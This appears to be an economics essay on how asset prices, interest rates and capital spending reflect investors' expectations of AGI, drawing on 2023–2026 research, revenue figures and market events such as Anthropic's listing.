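Part of the price gap at 1 per cent arises simply because AI dividends might triple. If households valued a dollar equally before and after the leap, AI shares would still cost about 22 per cent more than others. Most of the doubling is therefore a payment for insurance. If the leap also has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, AI shares cost only 1.7 times as much as others, because investors would not receive the dividends in that case.

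AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface warns that a later result, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The price calculation doesn't depend on it. There is little evidence that real investors behave this way. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 per cent more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth explains some of that, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

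The premium could be negative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that an asset whose returns depend heavily on total AI investment may need a different risk premium from a safer one. An engineer at a chip company who put savings into AI shares would lose those savings and a job if AI disappointed, so the engineer should want a discount before buying. Chen's result holds only if the people who set the price stand to lose more from AI's success than from its failure. The premium should also shrink as companies such as Anthropic sell shares to the public, because households can then buy more of the protection they want.

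Households in Maresca's model pay extra for capital for a different reason. Capital, unlike bonds, brings them a larger share of AI labour when AI arrives, so they accept a lower return on it than on bonds. But every kind of capital in the model has this advantage, from chip factories to houses. This would raise asset prices in general without particularly increasing AI's share of wealth.

If Chen is right, high AI share prices are a misleading guide to AI's expected earnings. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, investors would pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends, and faster expected growth would explain only a small part of the difference.

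### How big AI would be just before AGI

In 2023 Christiano predicted that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth, by which he meant world output doubling every year. Full automation of the economy would then look like the continuation of a trend. He thought people who expected a more abrupt change had to predict a smaller figure, somewhere between $10 million, earned by "ten people in a basement", and $10 trillion.

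Yudkowsky had defended the abrupt view in 2021. He argued that world output is the sum of very many products, each made in several stages, so improving one stage seldom raises the total much. In his view, AI would have its main effect once it could bypass the human economy. He compared this to inventing an artificial bacterium, where having 95 per cent of the necessary technology doesn't produce even 10 per cent of the effect, because the bacterium can't yet reproduce.

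In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman gave a reason to expect large revenue earlier. As AI systems improve, they can manage more of their own introduction into firms and depend less on human colleagues, so their economic effect grows faster than their abilities. Yudkowsky's view allowed for, but didn't require, a year or two of powerful, strange technology before the end.

These views imply AI industries of very different sizes just before AGI. If AI companies earned 1 per cent of world output, their revenue would be $1.2 trillion a year. On Christiano's view it might be $30 trillion. If a quarter of revenue were left over as cash and investors expected no growth, the companies would be worth $3 trillion in the first case and $75 trillion in the second, or 0.6 and 15 per cent of today's wealth.

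However, investors who correctly anticipated AGI would expect growth. If they knew that an income of $10 trillion a year would begin in three years, they would pay about $75 trillion for it now, even if AI companies were still earning very little. AGI could therefore arrive abruptly even if the AI industry were already very valuable. The industry would be both small and cheap just before AGI only if investors failed to see it coming or expected that they wouldn't be able to keep or enjoy the money.

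### Revenue since 2023

Christiano guessed in 2023 that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion a year within two or three years, "if not faster". Revenue grew faster than that, with OpenAI and Anthropic alone taking in $17.7 billion in 2025. According to Peterson, OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month by March 2026, and Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $47 billion a year in May. Together, those rates come to over $71 billion a year. Azhar estimated revenue for the whole market outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026.

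Christiano regarded such growth as evidence for his view. There are six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion, and he supposed that people who expected an abrupt change should think AI revenue equally likely to stop on any of them. Passing $1 billion ruled out two steps, which multiplied the original odds in favour of his view by 1.5. Reaching $100 billion would rule out four in total, multiplying the original odds by 3. By that rule, the evidence has doubled in strength since 2023.

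Byrnes objected that his opponents had never made the prediction. He argued that believing AGI will arrive abruptly doesn't imply anything about how much money other software will make, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. He didn't think language models were early versions of AGI, so he considered their sales no more relevant than those of any other software.

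He also thought $1 billion was far too easy a target. The translation industry is worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor but free machine translation in the 1990s. No reasonable person would have expected AI to stall below $1 billion a year. Both sides expected it to reach that revenue, so reaching it couldn't help decide between them.

Christiano replied that anyone who expects AGI to change the world suddenly must also expect that weaker AI won't have changed it already. They must therefore believe that something limits weaker AI's earnings, and he asked what could make $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible. He accepted one answer, which was that AGI might come before weaker systems have time to grow.

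Byrnes was right that the six equal steps were Christiano's invention, so the factors of 1.5 and 3 are weak evidence. His argument from translation was good when applied to $1 billion in annual revenue, but it doesn't explain $110 billion, nearly twice the size of the whole translation industry. He also expected language models to level off at mainly assisting skilled people, though he stressed that he might be wrong. That now looks much less likely, because OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them.

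Revenue still has to grow about ninetyfold to reach $10 trillion, which would take six and a half years if it doubled every year. If early AGI arrives in two or three years, AI companies will probably still be a small part of the economy then. In that case, the abrupt view would have been right about revenue, for a reason Christiano had allowed for.

### Taxes, state ownership and benefits nobody sells

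Christiano suggested that AI's costs might be a better measure than its revenue, because large companies may use their AI themselves instead of selling it. Market value partly solves this problem, since investors will pay for profits from either selling AI or using it. But they pay only for income they expect to receive.

A 50 per cent tax on a flat income of $1 trillion cuts its market value from $10 trillion to $5 trillion at a 10 per cent discount rate, even if the AI produces as much as before. A small yearly tax on the value of the shares can reduce their value by more in dollars if the income is growing. If the $1 trillion income grows with the economy and θ is 1, a yearly tax of 0.5 per cent cuts the shares' value from $100 trillion to $67 trillion, because it raises the gap between the discount rate and growth from 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Patel worried that a wealth tax starting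 at 0.5 per cent would rise over time, as income tax did. Investors who expected that would value the shares even lower.

Investors would also pay less if they feared that a government might seize a company. A 5 per cent chance of seizure each year lowers the value of the flat income from $10 trillion to about $6.7 trillion, even if no seizure happens. Trammell preferred a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, which the government could use to buy AI shares for everyone. He hoped that politicians would not instead take over whichever company the public had heard of.

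Taxes on AI's owners can also affect share prices if people are buying the shares as insurance. In Chen's model, if the typical household starts with 70 per cent of all consumption and the government wastes a tenth of what it collects, a 20 per cent tax on what AI owners consume after the leap would be enough to restore the household's old level of consumption. Households would no longer need the insurance, so AI shares would lose most of their premium.

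State ownership can keep the same income from being counted in wealth statistics. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns. A household that received $1,000 a year from publicly owned computers would have no asset to record. If the government gave the household shares that paid the same amount, it would have about $10,000 of extra wealth. Imas preferred shares because a household that lives on a government cheque depends on whoever is in power. Choosing which shares to hand out is difficult, since today's leading developer might end up worthless. If a government took over AGI for military purposes, it might sell nothing, and the AGI would have no market price.

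Market value also leaves out the benefit to users, and it can fall as that benefit grows. At an elasticity of 1, increasing the stock of accelerators from 20 million to 50 million gives users two and a half times as much work for the same $876 billion. The owners pay for more power, so their yearly income, net of power and hosting, falls from about $806 billion to $701 billion.

Some gains will show up in the value of other companies. If an AI model helps find a new drug, the drug company may keep nearly all the profit because it runs the trials and sells the product. Peterson points out that the AI developer might get only its usual fee, or might negotiate royalties or a share of the business. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing and payments that depend on results, and OpenAI has taken a stake in Thrive Holdings. The same drug could add to AGI's share of wealth or to the pharmaceutical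 industry's, depending on the contract.

Christiano's 2021 guess suggests how large the uncounted part might be. He thought that by the time AI took over its own improvement, companies researching and making hardware and software might account for 10 to 20 per cent of GDP, while "alien accountants" looking at Earth would value those companies at more than 80 per cent of GDP. If he meant market value, that would be at least $96 trillion today, or 19 per cent of household wealth.

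Market value can also be too high. When a private company sells new shares, its headline valuation prices every existing share the same as the new ones, even though the new ones often come with special protections. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* cites a finding that headline valuations exceed the fair value of ordinary shares by about 48 per cent on average. Correcting for an overstatement of that size would reduce OpenAI's $852 billion valuation to about $580 billion, though the average comes from much smaller companies.

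A larger distortion comes from wages. Suppose AGI that costs almost nothing to run takes over work that earned people $10 trillion a year, and those people find no other productive work. The world produces no more than before, but recorded wealth rises by $100 trillion at a 10 per cent discount rate, because wealth statistics include the AGI owners' future profits but never included the workers' future pay.

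## Testing whether investors do anticipate AGI

Every estimate so far assumes that investors correctly anticipate AGI. If they do, their beliefs should already affect prices and spending. The table shows what we would expect to see if well-informed investors thought early AGI was likely within about five years, and compares it with conditions in 2026.

| | With correct anticipation | In 2026 | Other possible explanations |
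|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Much higher, if AGI would speed up growth or might kill everyone | 2.7 per cent on 30-year US bonds in May, after a large rise since 2021 | Government borrowing, central banks fighting inflation |
| Chip makers' shares | Higher, unless higher interest rates cancel the extra profit | Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, but chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November | Demand for today's AI, worries about financing |
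| AI developers' shares | Higher for firms likely to keep some of the gain | Anthropic worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading | Fast growth in sales of today's AI |
| Shares of firms open to displacement | Lower, before their sales fall | The main study of AI model releases did not test them | Ordinary competition, higher interest rates |
| Capital spending | Well above what today's AI can justify | $755 billion forecast for five US firms, or 2.4 per cent of US output | Demand for today's AI, a race between firms |

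A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Economists can read it directly from inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

### Growth, extinction and interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates are the best evidence of what investors believe about AI. People have less reason to save if they expect either to die within ten years or to become much richer, so either belief would raise rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise or lower their prices.

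The paper considers AI that either raises world growth above 30 per cent a year or wipes out humanity. In the formula r = ρ + θg, with ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 30 per cent gives a real interest rate of 31 per cent, far above anything in modern experience.

That figure assumes investors are certain. The next table keeps the other assumptions but varies the probability that, three years from now, economic growth jumps from 2 per cent a year to 30 per cent a year.

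| Chance of the boom | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 22.6% | 28.2% |

The 30-year rate rises slowly at first as investors come to see a boom as more likely, because a safe bond is most useful to its owner if the boom never comes. A one-in-five chance of extinction within a few years would also raise the rate to about 3.7 per cent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think such a change is likely, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it.

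Early AGI would also affect rates less than AI that can do everything. The 10-year rate would be about 10 per cent if investors were certain that early AGI would double output over ten years, on top of ordinary growth, and 4 per cent if they thought there was a one-in-five chance of this.

Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds were usually followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data begin between 1985 and 1999, so they cover very few separate periods of that length.

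A second test used professional forecasts from as many as 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If that relationship held, growth of 30 per cent would add about 15 points to real rates, although no country in the data has grown nearly that fast. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The 2023 version of the paper also has an unfinished section on a test of cause and effect based on news about valuable patents.

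The evidence on extinction comes from studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi led people to save more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In the January 2023 essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for several decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

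### How AGI could leave rates low

Extra money might be worth more after AGI, even to people who were already much richer, if AGI created new things to buy. Someone who expects to be able to buy thirty more years of healthy life in 2040 has a strong reason to save now. Chow and colleagues credit this argument to Trammell and accept that, if it holds, the prospect of beneficial AI wouldn't raise interest rates, though they reply that the prospect of extinction still would. Their historical data also count against the argument, because economies produced new goods throughout the period and rates still tended to rise with expected growth. For the argument to hold, AGI's products would have to make saving much more attractive than earlier inventions did.

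Money could also become more valuable to the people AGI makes poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Much of the gain goes to shareholders, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may gain little and lose wages, so they want to save more. In Maresca's earlier model, where households competed for AI labour, expecting AGI pushed interest rates up.

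In Chow and colleagues' theory, interest rates may also fall if people expect AI to raise average income but make the worst outcomes worse, because they may save more to protect themselves. So the test works best for an AGI whose benefits most savers expect to share, or for one that might kill them all.

A trader who thinks the interest rate is mistaken can profit before AGI arrives if other investors change their minds. When the 30-year real rate rises by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its price, and anyone who has bet against it gains immediately. Without the chance of an early gain, traders might have little reason to correct the rate, because those who expect extinction couldn't spend their winnings afterwards and those who expect abundance would hardly need them.

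Waiting for a bet on AGI to pay off could still be expensive. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin compared this to betting on elections. Four years before a vote, betting odds can overstate a hopeless candidate's chances because betting against that candidate ties up money until the election.

### What real rates have done

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds at 2.7 per cent in May 2026. In the simple model above, ordinary growth of 1.7 per cent would produce that rate without any AGI. But nobody knows what the rate would have been if AI had never improved. If the rate would have been 1.7 per cent, a one-in-four chance of an imminent boom would be enough to explain the difference.

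Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. He attributed some of that rise to technology firms' capital spending but thought rates were still far too low for a singularity. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates, roughly twice the average estimate in his own paper. By that rule, the 10 per cent growth that some AI executives talk about would mean real rates near 10 per cent. He himself forecast "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard" for the next five years.

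Rates look low even for a much smaller boom. In the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, output per hour grew by 3.6 per cent a year instead of 1.7 per cent. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, judged that real rates in August 2026 were lower than another boom of that kind would imply.

AI may have had little to do with the rise since 2021. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI model releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings for none of it. The method would miss any AI news that reached investors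 between releases, such as a technology firm announcing a bigger budget for data centres.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar fall over longer periods. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, US bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Falls this large were rare around dates picked at random from the same years. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear reaction.

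In a simple model, these falls would mean that the average release reduced expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points, which seems implausibly large. Halperin said the pattern would suggest that the releases had disappointed investors on average. But the falls came mainly around the 17 releases when users of the forecasting website Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier, so investors would have to have been disappointed by models that impressed forecasters.

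Other explanations, including Maresca's model, fit good news better. Another is that AI makes wealthy shareholders richer and they save most of the gain, which pushes rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly moved around the releases.

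The results also depend on which models are included. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) suggests that, across both kinds of release, investors' expectations may not have changed much. The reaction to closed models alone is therefore weak evidence that investors expect less from AI.

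### What capital spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter collected data on the five firms' capital spending from company accounts and forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
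| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the firms also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on things like warehouses. Even so, the 2026 figure is well above that of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which peaked at about 1.5 per cent of output.

It is still only about 3% of the $25 trillion that Epoch AI's planner would have invested in 2025. But most of that $25 trillion goes on reaching full automation quickly, so the gap doesn't prove that real investors fail to anticipate AGI. In the worked example, investors who correctly anticipate early AGI buy only $2 trillion of accelerators if the elasticity of demand is 1. If the forecasts are right, the five firms will have spent nearly $2.5 trillion between 2024 and 2027.

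Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer what the firms' managers believe. They assume that managers invest until the last dollar earns only the ordinary return, and that the amount of equipment a firm wants rises in proportion to its productivity. A quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have been enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion.

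From 2024 to 2027 the firms spend $2,452 billion. Some of this replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest makes the stock larger. If productivity jumps by a factor of m, the firms expand the stock to m times $620 billion and then maintain it at that size. This gives

m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

So the spending makes sense if AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

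| Further jumps | Chance | Extra US output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Extra output averages about 26 per cent across the three cases, on top of ordinary growth. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, rather than estimating it from data.

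The 2.7-fold jump has a better basis, but it measures managers' beliefs, which could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter also assume the jump has already happened. If the firms are building partly for abilities they expect AI to have later, today's spending implies a smaller jump. No firm had issued an official forecast for 2027, and applying the same method only to 2024–2026 reduces the jump to about 2.0.

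Firms may also overbuild because each hopes to win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming that every firm expected to be the only survivor. The jump needed to justify each firm's spending then ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. All five firms must therefore expect large gains, even if each is too optimistic about its own market share.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of another jump in the years after 2030. Companies in the S&P 500 pay yearly dividends worth about 1 per cent of their share price. If investors want a real return of 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year. A 4 per cent chance each year of a jump this size would provide that growth. This step is much weaker because Wachter and Wachter attribute all the expected dividend growth to AI, including growth at companies such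 as soft-drink makers. They also leave out the cash that companies return to investors through share buybacks.

The model helps explain how heavy spending can coexist with fairly low interest rates. Long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year but comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, so people still want safe bonds in case the next jump doesn't come. With moderate aversion to risk, the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point even once AI dominates the economy, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points.

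### Share prices in the autumn of 2026

Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than double its revenue a year earlier. In September, after OpenAI released its Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent on the next trading day, while those of CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to OpenAI, rose by 15 per cent. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra had put OpenAI back ahead of its rivals. Investors seem to have been responding to OpenAI's renewed lead rather than changing their beliefs about AGI.

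In September the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were still private. Halperin gave this as one reason not to rely on share prices. Anthropic went public on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

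Under Peterson's main assumptions, justifying that price requires yearly revenue of about $2.7 trillion by the tenth year. With a lower discount rate and higher profit margins, about $700 billion would be enough. Investors could believe in the lower figure without expecting AGI, but the higher one would be hard to reach unless AI took over a lot of paid cognitive work.

The price has also moved too much to indicate a stable belief. Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

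AI shares as a whole had already fallen sharply. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors were worried about financing and the return on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

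Falls like this can happen even if investors judge the odds correctly. In the worked example, an accelerator is worth about $70,000 when there is a one-in-five chance of AGI in two years. If bad news halves that chance, the accelerator's value falls 21 per cent, to $55,000. Someone who saw only the price couldn't tell whether investors had corrected a mistake or learned something new.

A test of displacement would need to compare consultancies and software makers with firms whose work AI can't do, such as builders, because higher interest rates can lower the share prices of both groups. Even then, the first effect could be positive or negative. A consultancy that replaces half its staff with AI earns more until its competitors do the same and clients demand lower fees.

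### When investors get it wrong

Suppose investors don't anticipate AGI, so only 5 million accelerators exist when it arrives instead of 20 million. At an elasticity of 2, an hour of a copy's work sells for $44.72 instead of $22.36, but yearly revenue is lower, at $2.0 trillion instead of $3.9 trillion. At an elasticity of 1, the price is $20.00 instead of $5.00, and yearly revenue is $876 billion either way.

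The few investors who saw AGI coming would make a fortune. At an elasticity of 2, competing developers would bid the rent of an accelerator up to about $44.72 an hour, so its owner would recover the $40,000 purchase price in 38 days. If rents stayed that high, an investor who had bought 100,000 accelerators for $4 billion would collect about $39 billion in the first year.

Some investors are already betting on AI. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute about reports that a fund run by Aschenbrenner, with Shulman's involvement, had $1.5 billion and had earned a 47 per cent return from such bets. One fund's success doesn't show that the market is wrong, because people who lose money on similar bets seldom talk about it. Halperin bought shares in TSMC as a teenager and sold them in the week the market hit bottom.

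Once other investors expected AGI too, prices would change abruptly. If the 30-year real rate jumped from 2.7 per cent to the 5.3 per cent that the earlier table gives for an even chance of a boom, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose more than half its value. Pension funds that had bought such bonds for safety could show large losses. The US government owes about 120 per cent of a year's output, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it about 1.2 per cent of output a year. Faster growth would bring in more tax, but the interest bill might rise first.

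Investors can also expect too much. Suppose they buy 20 million accelerators for an AGI that doesn't arrive, and customers for existing AI would pay $2.00 an hour for only 8 million of them. At an elasticity of 1, the rent falls to $0.80 an hour. After paying for power and hosting, owners keep $0.40 an hour instead of the $1.60 needed for an ordinary return, so a $40,000 accelerator is worth only about $10,000. Owners lose $600 billion of the $800 billion they spent, and any who borrowed more than $10,000 per accelerator can't fully repay their lenders.

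If the elasticity is 0.5, the rent falls to $0.40, which covers only power and hosting. About 2 million accelerators then stand idle, and the rest earn their owners nothing.

Long contracts determine who goes bankrupt first. A developer that had agreed to rent 2 million accelerators at $2.00 an hour would be paying $21 billion a year more than it would at the market price of $0.80. If it ran out of money, the accelerators' owners would have to find new customers at $0.80, and some owners would be unable to repay their lenders. Wachter and Wachter warn that if the expected boom doesn't come, the current building programme will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

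They are more optimistic about overbuilding for a technology that works. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned more than 60 per cent of it. Most of the abandonment happened decades after the boom, when cars and highways took over. Income per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

The comparison is less reassuring for investors who are right about AGI but several years too early. Railway companies could keep using their track until demand caught up, whereas an accelerator in the example lasts only four years. If AGI arrived in the sixth year, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but the owners would have to replace the accelerators.
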